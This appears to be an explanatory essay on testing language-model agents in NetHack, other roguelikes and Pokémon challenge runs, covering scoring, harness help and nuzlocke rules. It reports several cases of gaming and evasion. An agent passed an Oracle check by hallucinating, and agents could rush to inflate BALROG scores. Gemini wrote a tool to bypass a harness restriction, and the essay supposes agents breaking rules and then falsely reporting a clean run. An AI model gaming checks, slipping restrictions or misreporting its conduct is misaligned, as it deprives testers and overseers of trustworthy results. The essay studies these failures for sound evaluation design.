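A score of 2.4% means that the run reached a point from which humans won about one game in forty, not that it completed 2.4% of the game.

Because the score is the larger of two numbers, very different runs can also get similar scores. In the September 2026 results, Gemma-4-31B, using basic commands, had an average deepest level of only 1.05 but averaged 1.45% progress, which must have come almost entirely from fighting. Llama-3.2-3B got deeper with ready-made skills, reaching level 1.78 on average, but scored 0.88%.

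A more serious weakness is that the curves are based on human players, who usually collect armour and gain strength on the way down. An agent that runs straight down the stairs with its starting equipment gets the same credit for reaching level 8 as a well-prepared person, although it is much less likely to survive there. A developer who wanted a higher BALROG score could therefore tell the agent to rush downward. The measure works best for comparing agents whose developers haven't tuned them to it.

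Simpler milestones have problems too. *Motif*, a 2024 project, trained a NetHack program with rewards based on a language model's opinion of what looked like progress, and one of its tasks was to find the Oracle. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that the program passed by getting its character to hallucinate, which in NetHack makes monsters look like other, randomly chosen creatures. The automatic check only looked for an Oracle symbol next to the player, so it accepted a monster that happened to look like the Oracle. A tester can avoid this mistake by also checking the dungeon level, but watching some of the successful runs is safer.

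### Giving the model larger actions

Cupiał and colleagues wanted to know how much of the models' trouble came from having to choose every small action. They wrote CodeHack, a library of Python procedures for common NetHack tasks, and gave agents 78 of these as "skills". The exploring skill, for instance, walks the character around unexplored parts of the level. It stops when it has finished, when the character loses health, or when a new enemy comes within reach, and the model then makes its next decision.

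The experiment compared agents that could use only basic commands, only skills, or both. All the agents had the same map memory, inventory tracking and text descriptions, so only the available actions differed. Each of fourteen models played 64 games per condition, except GPT-5, which played 32 because of its cost.

| Model | Progress, basic commands | Progress, skills | Average deepest level, basic commands | Average deepest level, skills |
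|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.78% | 4.64% | 1.50 | 5.73 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 1.31% | 3.41% | 1.59 | 4.28 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.45% | 3.21% | 1.05 | 4.06 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.39% | 2.88% | 1.28 | 4.06 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.76% | 2.24% | 1.05 | 3.09 |
| Average of all 14 | 0.69% | 1.98% | 1.19 | 2.88 |

With basic commands, GPT-5 did barely better than o1-preview had in 2024, although the two set-ups differed in several ways. With skills, it reached the fourth level in 84% of games, up from 3%. The cost per game also fell from $50.41 to $6.44, because the Python code made most of the moves.

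Some of this gain came from the researchers' knowledge of NetHack. The library includes skills for writing Elbereth and for getting Excalibur, so the agent also gets good ideas from the list of skills. But when the researchers removed one group of skills at a time, performance dropped most without exploration, navigation and searching. That fits with Fable 5's run in Hu's Pokémon hack, where most of the trouble was also in getting around.

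The skills don't cover everything. In one game, GPT-5 was in a closed treasure vault when a guard told it to drop its gold and follow him, which no skill could do. But the agent could also use basic commands in this game, and after opening some irrelevant menus and trying to explore, it dropped all 650 gold pieces and walked out. In another game, the skill for ranged attacks wrongly reported that the agent had nothing to throw. GPT-5 used basic commands to throw a javelin and killed a gas spore, a floating monster that explodes when it dies, so it is best killed from a distance. On average, agents that had both kinds of action made nearly as much progress as those with only skills (1.88%), but cost more than twice as much.

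Training on the game made a large difference. After imitating games by Gemma-4-31B and then practising with the skills, Qwen-3.5-4B averaged 5.25%, compared with 4.64% for GPT-5, a difference within the margin of error. A tester who saw only these scores couldn't tell the two models apart, but the scores are not good evidence that a model with four billion parameters is as generally capable as GPT-5.

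The researchers also tested whether practice at NetHack helped Llama 3.1 8B with MiniHack, a set of short tasks with the same rules and monsters. It did, but unevenly. With skills, the model's average success rate rose from 56.5% to 61.8%. It got better at finding its way through corridors and worse at one task that requires killing a monster with a wand. With basic commands, its success rate rose from 12.2% to 24.8%, again mostly because it did better in the corridors.

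### The first win

Cupiał and colleagues write that their agents "do not come close to solving NetHack". The strongest model they tested was GPT-5, which was no longer OpenAI's best by then. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, won the game on 21 September 2026. Kenny (2026) writes in *An LLM Beat NetHack* that, as far as he can determine, this was the first recorded win by a language-model agent.

Kenny, who blogs as kenforthewin, had been building NetHack harnesses since at least January, when he thought the way to win was to handcraft the perfect interface for the model. In the end, Astra wrote the whole harness, and Kenny didn't read the code. The harness gives the model the text screen with some added structure, lets it send several actions at once with safeguards against continuing blindly, and uses code for tedious jobs. The agent keeps its memory in files so that it doesn't depend on one long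 conversation. It was also allowed to look things up, including in NetHack's source code.

Astra came close to winning on its first attempt and succeeded on its third, after 37,140 game turns. It played a dwarvish Valkyrie, a tough fighter that experienced players often recommend to beginners. The game took place on Hardfought, a public server that keeps its own record of each game, so the agent couldn't copy a saved game and restore it after a mistake.

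This is a large jump from an average of 4.64%. To win, a player has to gather the right equipment over thousands of turns, descend to the bottom of the dungeon, and come back up through some of the hardest parts of the game, all without making a fatal mistake. The win is strong evidence that the agent can apply rules consistently over a very long task, an ability that Paglieri and colleagues found missing in 2024. It isn't evidence that the agent can discover rules, because the agent could read the source code.

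Three games are too few to show how reliably Astra can win. One win in three is compatible with a true win rate of anything from about 1% to 90%, and even that range assumes Astra played all three games in the same way. Ryan and colleagues, who work at the software-testing company Antithesis, describe the bots' wins and Astra's as narrow escapes that depended on lucky dungeons and beginner-friendly characters. They have a competing product to promote, but the objection is reasonable. Twenty more games with randomly chosen characters would largely answer it.

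Antithesis's system finds a winning sequence of moves within five minutes in nearly 80% of NetHack dungeons. It searches many possible continuations of a game for one that leads to victory, so a death ends only one branch of the search, while an ordinary player gets only one continuation. The result shows that most dungeons can be won, which makes bad luck a less convincing explanation for an agent's losses, though a player can't know in advance which moves will turn out well.

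### How runs end

Paglieri and colleagues report that GPT-4o often died in NetHack from eating rotten food, even though it correctly called this very dangerous when asked. They call this a "knowing-doing gap". A character with food poisoning normally has ten turns or more to live, and except early in the game, praying usually cures it. So an agent that dies this way has often made two mistakes, eating the food and then failing to seek a cure in time.

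The harness may have contributed to the mistake. A dead monster's body becomes dangerous to eat after about fifty turns, but BALROG showed the model only its last sixteen observations. If the monster had died before those, the model couldn't determine the body's age. It still played badly, because a careful player wouldn't eat a body of unknown age. But the mistake looks more like a failure to account for missing information than a failure to recall the rule. A tester could distinguish the two by showing the model each body's age and checking whether the deaths stop.

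Agents can also die by committing to too many moves at once. *Playing Rogue with LLMs* let models send lists of actions, then raised the concern that a monster could appear on the third of eight steps to the left. CodeHack's interruptions and the safeguards in Astra's harness both deal with this problem. Without such protections, an agent can die while carrying out a plan that was sensible when it made it. Such a death shows a weakness in the harness but little about how well the model plans.

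Deaths that come from poor long-term planning are harder to recognise, because the fatal decision may have come hundreds of turns earlier. Suppose an agent hurries down to the sixth level with its starting equipment and a pack of soldier ants kills it. It may have fought the ants perfectly. Its mistake was going down too early, which did no immediate harm. Starvation also results from earlier mistakes. In the hardest MiniHack task, the agent must get through a maze before it runs out of food, then cross lava and kill a minotaur. An agent that starves there has wasted a little time in many places. GPT-5 solved this task in a quarter of its attempts when using skills, and in none when using basic commands.

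To learn about an agent's planning from a death, a tester has to find the last point in the log where a good player could still have saved the character. If that point is one turn before the death, the agent probably missed an immediate danger, but if it is a thousand turns before, the agent may never have had a workable plan.

Permanent death makes this effort worthwhile, because one bad decision can end the run. In a game without it, such as ordinary Pokémon, an agent can finish by trying again after each defeat.

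Weak agents' runs often end before the character dies. The hobbyist benchmark Rogue-Bench ended a run if the character stayed in the same place for fifty turns or if ten minutes passed. On its *Leaderboard* from May 2026, 12 of the 25 language-model runs ended because the character had stopped moving, 9 because time ran out, and at most 4 because the character died.

### Other roguelikes

The ten-minute limit in those Rogue tests favours fast programs. The best of five small language models collected 23 points, compared with 923 for Rog-O-Matic, a hand-written program from the 1980s. But Rog-O-Matic pressed between 2,127 and 9,239 keys per run, and no language model pressed more than 571. Claude Haiku 4.5 made only 59 to 77 decisions per run and was still playing when time ran out in all five runs. A limit on decisions or game turns would be fairer.

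The benchmark also uses the same dungeon for every run, so it loses the main advantage of a roguelike. In ten of the runs, the agent picked up six pieces of gold, presumably the same small pile each time. A developer could tune an agent to that dungeon as easily as to a Pokémon map.

Language models do much better at newer roguelites in which the player collects cards. In Slay the Spire, players climb a tower, adding cards to a deck and fighting with the cards they draw. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports that leading models win more than 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest, although a few months earlier they could barely win at all. Tom's Hardware's *AI enthusiast builds GPT-6 Astra-powered bot* describes an agent that repeatedly beat the hardest difficulty of Balatro, a roguelite based on poker hands, using Python for the calculations.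 In these games, the player can read what each card does, and there is no maze to get lost in, so agents avoid the navigation problems that hold them back in NetHack and Pokémon.

Specialist systems can still be stronger. *Amber Eye* (8e9f) describes a program that won 90 of 100 Slay the Spire games with one character at a very high difficulty. It learned from scratch by playing about 13.8 million games over a month on a desktop computer. *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax* (Cornelisse, 2026) describes a network that earned 71% of the maximum reward in Craftax, a game of crafting and dungeon exploration, after 20 billion training steps. Like the StarCraft program, neither could play another game without being retrained from scratch.

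Sometimes the harness plays much of the game. In *Orak* (2025), a benchmark covering several video games, language models play the roguelike Darkest Dungeon. Fixed rules control exploration of the dungeon and the model makes only the combat decisions, so a good result would be evidence about its tactics but not about its ability to explore.

Hardly any results exist for the traditional roguelikes that might suit a tester best. *Dungeon Crawl Stone Soup as an Evaluation Domain for Artificial Intelligence* proposed that game as a test in 2019 because it is complex, hides much of the map and sets no time limit on moves. At the time, the best hand-written bot, qw, won about 15% of shorter games with a carefully chosen character and about 1% of the longest games with a different one. nkhoit's *dcss-ai* (2026) includes a language-model agent that plays the game on a public stream, but the project's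 listing gives no win rate. Nobody seems to have published language-model results for Brogue, a more compact descendant of Rogue, or for Caves of Qud, a science-fantasy roguelike with a long story.

These games are less famous than NetHack, but players have written guides to all of them. A tester looking for rules that a model hasn't read about could start from NetHack. Fans have used its public source code to make many variants with different monsters, items and rules, and Hardfought hosts a number of them. The tester could also make a private change, for example so that writing Elbereth, the game's best-known defence, attracts monsters. An agent with no access to the altered code would have to notice the change while playing. The tester could use the same agent playing ordinary NetHack as the control, and could repeat the comparison as often as the budget allowed, since both versions generate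 new dungeons.

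## Adding nuzlocke rules and other limits

Free retries can make a Pokémon run look better than it was. In 2025 Joel Zhang, an independent developer, had an agent built around Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro play Pokémon Blue twice. On the second run, the agent needed seven tries to beat the Elite Four and the Champion. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on the model, correctly lists that run as a fully autonomous completion of the game. Under hardcore nuzlocke rules, the run would have ended at the first failed try.

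### What each rule prevents

| Rule | What the agent can no longer do |
|---|---|
| A Pokémon that faints is dead, and losing the whole team ends the run | Repeat a battle until it wins |
| Only the first Pokémon met in each area may be caught | Replace losses freely, or collect the team that guides recommend |
| Level cap | Train until the next opponent is harmless |
| No items in battle | Buy safety |
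| "Set" battle style | Switch for free after each knockout |

The level cap matters because a Pokémon twenty levels above its opponent wins almost regardless of what its player does. For Pokémon Red and Blue, Nuzlocke University's *Hardcore Nuzlocke Level Caps by Generation* (2022) gives a cap of 14 for the first gym, 21 for the second and 65 for the Champion. The cap jumps from 29 to 43 after the fourth gym (in Pokémon Yellow, from 32 to 50), so for a while an agent can get far ahead of the ordinary trainers it meets. A tester who cares about those battles could add a cap or two in between. Even a tight cap doesn't limit how long an agent spends fighting wild Pokémon to reach it.

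The ban on items stops a rich player from using potions to heal faster than the opponent can do damage. The agent can still heal between battles, and Gary allows items held by a Pokémon, which work automatically.

By default, when the player knocks out one of a trainer's Pokémon, the game names the next one and offers a free switch, so a model that knows which types beat which can pick the right counter every time. Set mode removes this offer. The agent can still switch, but doing so uses up a turn, and the new Pokémon takes a hit as it arrives. The agent therefore has to think about the opponent's next Pokémon before knocking out the current one.

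The first-encounter rule adds luck, which human players enjoy but which makes two runs harder to compare. One agent may get a strong Pokémon in the first cave and another a useless one. The tester could edit the game so that the first encounter in each area is the same for every agent.

Players also disagree about the details, so a tester has to write them down before the first run. Many apply the rules only once they have Poké Balls, and allow skipping a species they already own. Gary leaves it to the player whether a Pokémon received as a gift counts as an encounter. He defines an "area" by the catch location the game records for each Pokémon, but Pokémon Red doesn't record one, so its tester needs a list of areas. If the only Pokémon that can use Surf to carry the player over water dies, and the rules forbid using it "in any capacity", the agent may be unable to continue even though it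 hasn't lost a battle. Letting dead Pokémon use Surf outside battle, but not fight, avoids this.

In a much stricter variant, the player starts again as soon as any Pokémon faints. This rule would be easy to referee, but it lets a single unlucky hit end a run. It also rules out the good tactic of sacrificing a weak Pokémon so that a stronger one can enter the battle safely. The hardcore rules seem better for most tests.

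### The arithmetic of permanent death

Suppose a game has 50 dangerous battles, and a careful agent loses 2% of its battles while a careless one loses 10%. If agents can retry after each defeat with no other penalty, an agent with a chance *p* of losing needs on average 50/(1 − *p*) battles to win all 50, which is about 51 for the careful agent and 56 for the careless one. Their total playing times would hardly differ, since one wrong turn in a cave can take longer than five extra battles.

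If the first defeat ends the run, the agent has to win 50 times in a row, and the chance of that is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰.

| Chance of losing each battle | Battles needed with retries | Chance of winning 50 in a row | Average wins before the run ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 51 | 36% | 31 |
| 5% | 53 | 8% | 18 |
| 10% | 56 | 0.5% | 9 |

So a difference that was almost invisible with retries becomes a factor of about seventy.

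A tester could get some of this information from the ordinary game by counting defeats. The careful agent would have about one and the careless agent five or six. But an agent that can retry has little reason to be careful. Trying a battle to see what the opponent does, losing, and coming back with the right team is a sensible way to play ordinary Pokémon, and an agent that does this shouldn't get a worse mark for it. With permanent death, the agent has to find out what it can beforehand and decide whether it's ready.

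The calculation assumes that every battle is equally dangerous and that one doesn't affect the next, but neither is true of a nuzlocke. If a player wins a battle but loses two good Pokémon, the following battles are harder, so losing Pokémon tends to lead to losing more.

The model may also play worse when it is in trouble. PC Gamer's *Google AI happens to be really bad at playing Pokémon* reports that in the two Pokémon Blue runs, Gemini's play deteriorated when its team was low on health or had few uses of its attacks left, which Google DeepMind called "Agent Panic". This is a nuisance in ordinary Pokémon, but it could be the main reason runs end in a nuzlocke. However, the evidence comes from only those two runs, and some of what looks like worse play may just reflect the harder position of a weakened team. A tester could separate these explanations by switching off wild Pokémon and putting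 the agent in the same cave, sometimes with a healthy team and sometimes with a weakened one. The exit is equally hard to find either way, so if the agent gets lost more often with the weakened team, its reasoning has got worse.

### One result per run

Permanent death makes testing slow, because a run that may take days gives a single pass or fail. For an agent with a true success rate *s*, the standard error after *n* runs is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). At a 36% success rate, the standard error is about 15 percentage points after ten runs, and reducing it to 5 points would take about 92 runs. Four successes in ten would be compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 74%.

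Few testers could pay for that. In alphabetting's forum thread *Gemini 3 Pro vs. 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*, a reader estimated that one complete game of Pokémon Crystal cost $22,560, by pricing all 1.88 billion tokens as output. The real cost was probably lower, since input tokens are cheaper. At half that estimate, 92 complete runs would still cost about a million dollars. Failed runs would lower the total a little because they stop early.

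Pass-or-fail scoring is also useless when the challenge is too hard. Players of Super Kaizo Ironmon start Pokémon FireRed with a random Pokémon, must change to a new one partway through, and can't use many helpful items. GamesRadar's *Pokemon's hardest challenge has finally been completed after 15 months* reports that people made well over 100,000 attempts before anyone won, though nobody kept an official count. On such a test, a hopeless agent and one as good as the best human players would both score zero in any practical number of attempts.

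Measuring how far each run got before it ended gives a finer score than the pass rate. If one agent loses 5% of dangerous battles, another loses 10%, and each plays ten runs, there is a 43% chance that neither finishes a run, in which case their pass rates would be equal. But on average the first agent wins about 18 battles per run and the second about 9. Ten runs each are too few to be sure of that difference, but they would usually be enough to rank the agents correctly.

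The tester should measure how far an agent gets by counting only the battles that the game requires, such as those against gym leaders and the rival. If every battle counted, an agent could raise its score by repeatedly beating the weakest creatures on the first road. Each run also needs a step limit, because an agent could otherwise avoid dying by never leaving home. When a run reaches the limit or the money runs out, the tester should record that the agent survived to that point, not that it died.

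Testers may want to let the agent keep playing after the run officially ends. The score stops at the first lost battle, but the tester restores the team and watches the rest of the game. Otherwise nearly all the evidence comes from the early battles, and a tester could spend a large budget without seeing how the agent handles the Elite Four. The tester shouldn't tell the agent in advance, because it could then play as if it were allowed retries.

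### Who enforces the rules

A tester can build the rules into the game or write them in the agent's instructions, and the choice affects what the test measures.

The hard mode of Pokémon Yellow Legacy, a ROM hack of Pokémon Yellow, enforces limits in the game itself. According to Pokémon Legacy's *About Yellow Legacy*, it forces Set mode, disables items in battle and caps levels by gym. The agent can't break these rules even if it misunderstands or forgets them, so its results depend only on how well it plays. Hard mode doesn't include permanent death or the first-encounter rule.

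If those two rules exist only in the instructions, the agent has to remember and obey them because the game doesn't enforce them. After a healing centre restores a fainted Pokémon to full health, it looks the same on the screen as a living one, and the only record of its death is in the agent's notes. If the harness leaves out the death when it summarises those notes, the agent could use the Pokémon again.

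This makes written rules a decent test of memory and honesty, as long as the tester checks compliance independently. A program can read the game's memory and record every time a Pokémon's health reaches zero. At the end, the tester asks the agent which of its Pokémon died and whether it broke any rules, and compares the answers with the record. Nicknames otherwise only take up the agent's time at the on-screen keyboard, but here they help distinguish two Pokémon of the same species.

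When an agent uses a dead Pokémon, the tester can check its notes to work out why. If the notes no longer mentioned the death, the agent probably forgot. If they listed the Pokémon as dead, the agent disobeyed the rule, and if it then reported a clean run, it also made a false report. A tester who records all three as "failed" loses the most interesting part of the result. A tester who wants to measure only planning should enforce the rules in software, because an agent that unknowingly fights with dead Pokémon will seem better at planning than it is.

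Some rules can't be checked this way. Zhang instructed the agent playing Pokémon Crystal to trust what it observed rather than what it remembered from training. Readers in alphabetting's thread doubted that this had any effect. One of them quoted Zhang's own check, using a puzzle with shutters. When he asked the model about the puzzle in a separate conversation, it gave the correct solution more often than not, but the agent didn't use that solution in the game. Zhang took this as a sign that the instruction had suppressed the memory. Another reader objected that the model could be role-playing ignorance.

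The agent may also have recalled the solution only when asked about it directly, and not when it saw the puzzle on screen. Running it on the puzzle without the instruction would help to test this. Another suggestion in the thread was to edit the game so that the puzzle has a different solution, which would at least show whether the agent can solve it without the remembered answer. It is much easier to check whether an agent follows nuzlocke rules, since they concern its actions rather than its thoughts.

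Software limits can have gaps as well. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”* describes how Gemini 3 Pro, in the same Crystal run, wrote its own tool to get round a restriction on entering complicated button sequences. The article presents this as resourcefulness, which is fair because the restriction only made it tedious to rename a Pokémon. It would have been cheating if the restriction had been part of the challenge. The tester should tell the agent which limits are rules, then look for ways around them before the agent finds any.

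### The nearest runs so far

Nobody appears to have published a language model's run through a nuzlocke or one of the "Kaizo" hacks, which fans design to be extremely difficult. The nearest evidence comes from Zhang's project, Gemini Plays Pokémon.

Zhang's agent has reportedly completed Yellow Legacy in hard mode. That is harder than finishing the original, because the hack also has smarter opponents, and its makers gave the major trainers Pokémon and attacks meant to stop a player from sweeping through with one strong counter. Team levels in the fourth, fifth and sixth gyms also adjust. An agent under these rules can't overlevel or heal its way out of a battle. But it can lose and come back, so a finished run is evidence of careful play only if the agent lost few battles, and a tester would need to know how many it lost.

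Yellow Legacy is also a weak test of discovery. It keeps most of the original's route and story, and its makers link to a document that lists every trainer in the game. Some type matchups differ from the original Yellow. For example, Ghost attacks now do extra damage to Psychic Pokémon. Later official games have the same rule, so a model that mixed up its Pokémon games would get it right without noticing the change.

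The Pokémon Crystal run is more informative about losing. Zhang had Gemini 3 Pro and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro race through the game, which has sixteen badges and a hidden final opponent called Red. Gemini 3 Pro earned all sixteen badges and beat Red, and according to Quantum Zeitgeist it never lost a battle. Gemini 2.5 Pro had four badges when the race ended.

| | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
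| Badges | 16 | 4 |
| Beat Red | Yes | No |
| Time to finish | 17 days | 69 days (projected) |
| Tokens to finish | 1.88 billion | Over 15 billion (projected) |

The projections extrapolate from the older model's progress through a quarter of the badges to the whole game, and they assume it would have finished. The difference in badges earned is reliable enough without these projections.

The two models also fought differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro planned poorly and spent too long training. Gemini 3 Pro calculated the damage of attacks during battle, accounting for the opponent's statistics and the weather, and estimated the opponent's remaining health from the screen because the harness didn't supply it. Against the Elite Four, whom the player must fight one after another, it saved its team's health for the later battles. Nuzlocke players need this kind of care, which Gemini 3 Pro took even though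 no rule punished defeat.

The run still falls short of a nuzlocke. Quantum Zeitgeist mentions no level cap, so the agent may have outlevelled many of its opponents. An agent can also win every battle even if some of its Pokémon faint in most of them, but a nuzlocke player has to stop using any Pokémon that faints. The agent beat Red in a seven-hour battle with a plan it called "Operation Zombie Phoenix". The article doesn't explain the plan, but its name suggests that it involved reviving fainted Pokémon, which a nuzlocke forbids.

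The stricter rules would also make two of Gemini 3 Pro's weaknesses more damaging. It often noticed that it should rearrange its team, but put this off until it was already in a battle. In Set mode, each switch it made to correct this would give the opponent a free attack. It also often acted on untested guesses. It wasted hours on the game's radio because it assumed the controls went left and right when they went up and down. A similar mistake about a gym leader's team could end a nuzlocke.

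A single run without a defeat doesn't establish a low risk of defeat either. If the game had 50 dangerous battles, a clean run would be compatible with a chance of losing each one as high as about 6%, since an agent with that chance would still survive all 50 about once in twenty attempts. A reader in alphabetting's thread complained that one run of each model is not strong evidence. Other readers suspected that the newer model had trained on accounts of where the older one got stuck. On the page Gemini Plays Pokemon (2025), Zhang had asked viewers of his earlier stream not to treat it as a benchmark, but he was referring to comparisons with Claude, which used a different harness.

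A nuzlocke of Crystal with the same agent would be the obvious next experiment, since the ordinary run already exists for comparison. Yellow Legacy in hard mode would need less work, because the game enforces three of the rules and the tester would add only permanent death and the limit on catching. Pokémon Yellow Kaizo, a remake of a 2014 hack (Smith, 2026, *Free Pokémon Challenge is the 'Hardest Ever', Drops Ahead of Anniversary*), would be harder. It bars items in battle, and its "Not Fun Mode" forces Set mode and removes the hidden strength that Pokémon normally gain from fighting, which would otherwise let an agent keep strengthening its Pokémon after they reach a level cap.

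Yellow Kaizo also brings back the mazes of the older hack. Agents already get lost in ordinary Pokémon caves, so many runs might stall in a maze before reaching the battles that the rules are supposed to make dangerous. The tester could start each run from a saved game just outside a gym, with a fixed team, and score maze navigation separately.

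## Deciding how much help the agent gets

Every agent needs some harness, so the tester has to decide which parts of the game the harness may handle. A tester who starts each run outside a gym openly leaves the mazes out of the test. If the harness finds the way through the mazes, they are left out too, but someone who sees only the badge count won't notice.

### What the software can take over

To cross a town and heal its team at the Pokémon Center, an agent must recognise the building, locate its character, plan a route around the fences, notice when it has walked into one, and remember on arrival why it came. Software can do nearly all of this for the agent.

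| Aid | What the software does | What the model no longer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Memory reading | Supplies the location, health and dialogue as text | Read the screen |
| Overlay | Marks coordinates and walkable squares on the screenshot | Tell floor from furniture |
| Automatic map | Records the squares the character has seen | Join separate views into a map |
| Pathfinder | Works out a route and often walks it | Steer around obstacles |
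| Goal list | Names the next objective | Work out what the game wants |
| Helper model | Solves one kind of puzzle, or criticises recent play | Notice that it is stuck and needs another approach |

A helper is often the same model as the player, with a different prompt, so it brings no new ability. But by adding it, the developer has already decided that a certain kind of puzzle deserves separate thought, which the player would otherwise have to realise itself.

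An anonymous hobbyist added several of these aids to a basic harness that Hershey had published, and described the effects in *Research Notes* (2025). The hobbyist ran Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 on Pokémon Red. In the opening bedroom, all three usually mistook the bed or a plant for the staircase, headed straight for it, and took 50 to 70 actions to stumble on the real one. This happened even with an overlay that coloured blocked squares red and open ones cyan.

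Printing coordinates on the screenshot helped Claude use the walking tool by showing it which square was which. Letting the models attach permanent labels to squares stopped them from forgetting where the Pokémon Center was, though a wrong label could mislead them for hundreds of actions. Marking visited squares did little until the hobbyist told Claude to use the marks for a "depth-first search", a standard way of exploring a maze by following each branch to its end. Claude then made a credible attempt at a forest maze but gave up just short of the exit. Having the models draw their own maps in text probably did more harm than good. The models also needed the harness to give them the name of the town they were in, and they sometimes disputed it until the prompt included a firm statement that the name came straight from the game's memory.

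These are one person's impressions, from runs in which several things changed at once, so the smaller effects may not be real. The poor vision is hard to doubt, though, because others report it too. In NYU's *AI models compete in classic Pokémon game challenge*, Julian Togelius, who studies games and AI, says that a language model's first difficulty is working out what the pixels mean. Breunig (2025), in *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building*, quotes Google's report that Gemini 2.5 Pro had trouble working from the game's raw image, despite excellent scores on vision tests with real-world pictures. The harness therefore copied the on-screen text out of the game's memory, and Gemini played roughly as well with no picture. Badges won with this help don't show that the model can read a screen.

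### The Claude and Gemini harnesses of 2025

By April 2025, Gemini had got nearly twice as far through its Pokémon game as Claude, in about a third as many actions (68,000 against 215,000). Google employees publicised this. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* (2025) explains why the lead didn't show that Gemini was the better player.

The two harnesses had much in common. Each gave the model written advice on how to play, a marked-up screenshot, facts from the game's memory and a place to save plans. Each summarised old messages and had a second copy of the model criticise the first. They differed in these ways:

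| | Claude's harness (Hershey) | Gemini's harness (Zhang) |
|---|---|---|
| Game | Pokémon Red | Pokémon Blue, with graphics in the style of the next generation |
| Screen | Screenshot with a coordinate overlay | Screenshot with a grid and more detailed text labels |
| Map | None reported | A text map that fills in as Gemini explores |
| Getting about | Claude picks a square on the screen and a tool walks there | Gemini plots its own path or asks a second Gemini to plan one |
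| Boulder puzzles | No special helper reported | A second Gemini that works out the pushes |
| Critic | A second Claude | A second Gemini, every 25 turns |
| Changes to the harness | Mostly before the stream began | Throughout the first run |

Even with this list, people disagreed about who had more help. The article's author thought Claude arguably had the better pathfinding tool, since it reliably reached any valid square Claude asked for. A commenter replied that Claude could only ask for squares on the screen, so it still had to work out how to get around a wall. Gemini's helper could plan a route halfway across a map that Gemini had already explored, which could save a day of play in a maze. The commenter seems right about mazes, and the time saved would also help afterward, because an agent that spends a day in a maze may have forgotten its plan by the time it gets out.

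Gemini's pathfinder was a second Gemini that Zhang prompted to simulate an algorithm, such as breadth-first search, entirely in its written reasoning, with no route-finding code. Breadth-first search spreads outward from the start one square at a time until it reaches the goal. Gemini did the reasoning itself, though using an algorithm was Zhang's idea. The "Boulder Puzzle Strategist" worked the same way for Victory Road, the cave before the Elite Four, where the player must push boulders into place. Zhang writes on Gemini Plays Pokemon that Gemini sometimes managed without the strategist.

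After reviewing the last hundred actions, the critic wrote a "Walkthrough" of what to do next from Gemini's own memory of the game. A tester worried about contamination wouldn't want this, because the walkthrough, though often wrong, was meant to recall the published route. Zhang had considered giving Gemini a real guide but decided that would be unfair.

### Help that arrives during the run

Zhang built much of this while Gemini was playing. Gemini was stuck in a maze on floor B3F of Team Rocket's hideout until April 14, when Zhang added the pathfinder and it got through. He also tried ordering Gemini to stay on that floor and solve the maze, but it left anyway. After noticing that Gemini made up routes between floors, he changed the prompt to discourage it from planning them. He gave one outright hint, telling Gemini that it had to talk to a Team Rocket member twice to get a key. Having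 to talk twice was a bug that a later edition of the game fixed.

Zhang says in his defence that, apart from the key, he improved Gemini's reasoning in general and never told it how to pass a particular place. This describes the prompts fairly, but a developer who adds a maze helper while the agent is stuck in a maze is responding to that maze, even if the helper never mentions it. After enough changes of this kind, a harness can contain a solution to every obstacle in one game, even if it has no walkthrough.

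For the second run, Zhang wiped Gemini's memory and promised not to intervene. If a limitation of the system left Gemini stuck, perhaps for weeks, he would fix the harness and start again from the beginning. This is a good rule, and Gemini finished the game under it. But the harness still included everything he had learned from watching the first run of the same game. The second win shows that Gemini could finish Blue without further help, but it is much weaker evidence of how the same agent would do in a game Zhang had never watched it play.

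When someone on Reddit asked why Gemini was doing so much better than Claude, Zhang answered, "Better framework, in my opinion." The *Research Notes* runs fit that explanation. The hobbyist gave both models nearly the same harness and wasn't convinced that Gemini was meaningfully better, and suspected it had got further on the streams only because it could recognise a tree that the player has to cut down.

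The harness in those runs differed slightly between models because they needed messages formatted differently. OpenAI's o3 often overlooked information returned by a tool, so the hobbyist moved it into a follow-up message. Gemini needed the text joined into one block and placed before the picture. Sending every model identical messages would have handicapped some of them, so a fair comparison may need small differences in format.

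### Five models in one harness

The PokéAgent Challenge, a competition at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, was an attempt to standardize such comparisons. One of its two tracks was a speedrun, a race to complete a game as quickly as possible. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) describes harnesses along five dimensions.

| Dimension | Little help | A lot of help |
|---|---|---|
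| State (what the model is shown) | A screenshot | The full map, team, items and characters as data |
| Tools | Buttons | Pathfinding, planning tools, running code |
| Memory | Whatever fits in the context window | A searchable store of discoveries |
| Feedback | The next screenshot | A critic that reviews each decision |
| Fine-tuning | None | Training on the game |

They wrongly describe the Claude and Gemini streams as having no explicit mechanism for a model to evaluate its own decisions, and say their own project introduced one. Both streams already had critics for this in April 2025, three months before the competition opened, so even specialists can misdescribe a harness from the outside.

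The agents played Pokémon Emerald from the start to the first gym leader, a route with 15 milestones. They saw the screen and basic facts about their team, but not the state of puzzles, the items they carried or the attacks their Pokémon knew. The game ran in real time, even while a model was thinking. The streams pause the game between actions, so slow models aren't at a disadvantage there.

In the organisers' harness, a central model plans the route and calls on helpers to handle battles, solve gym puzzles, check whether an objective is really complete, and work out why the agent is stuck. The helper that works out why the agent is stuck compares its situation with accurate map data. The harness also includes ordinary pathfinding code. The organisers tried giving the agent fan wikis, but removed them because it sometimes applied advice for a different version of the game.

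They ran five models in this harness. Gemini 3 Flash was fastest, averaging about 2 hours 24 minutes, although it took more actions than Gemini 3 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes, and cost three to four times as much as the Gemini models. GPT-5.2 came in between. Because every model used the same harness, these gaps must come from the models or from how well the harness suited each one. The runs were timed in real time, so the results also depend on how quickly a model answers, not only on how well it chooses.

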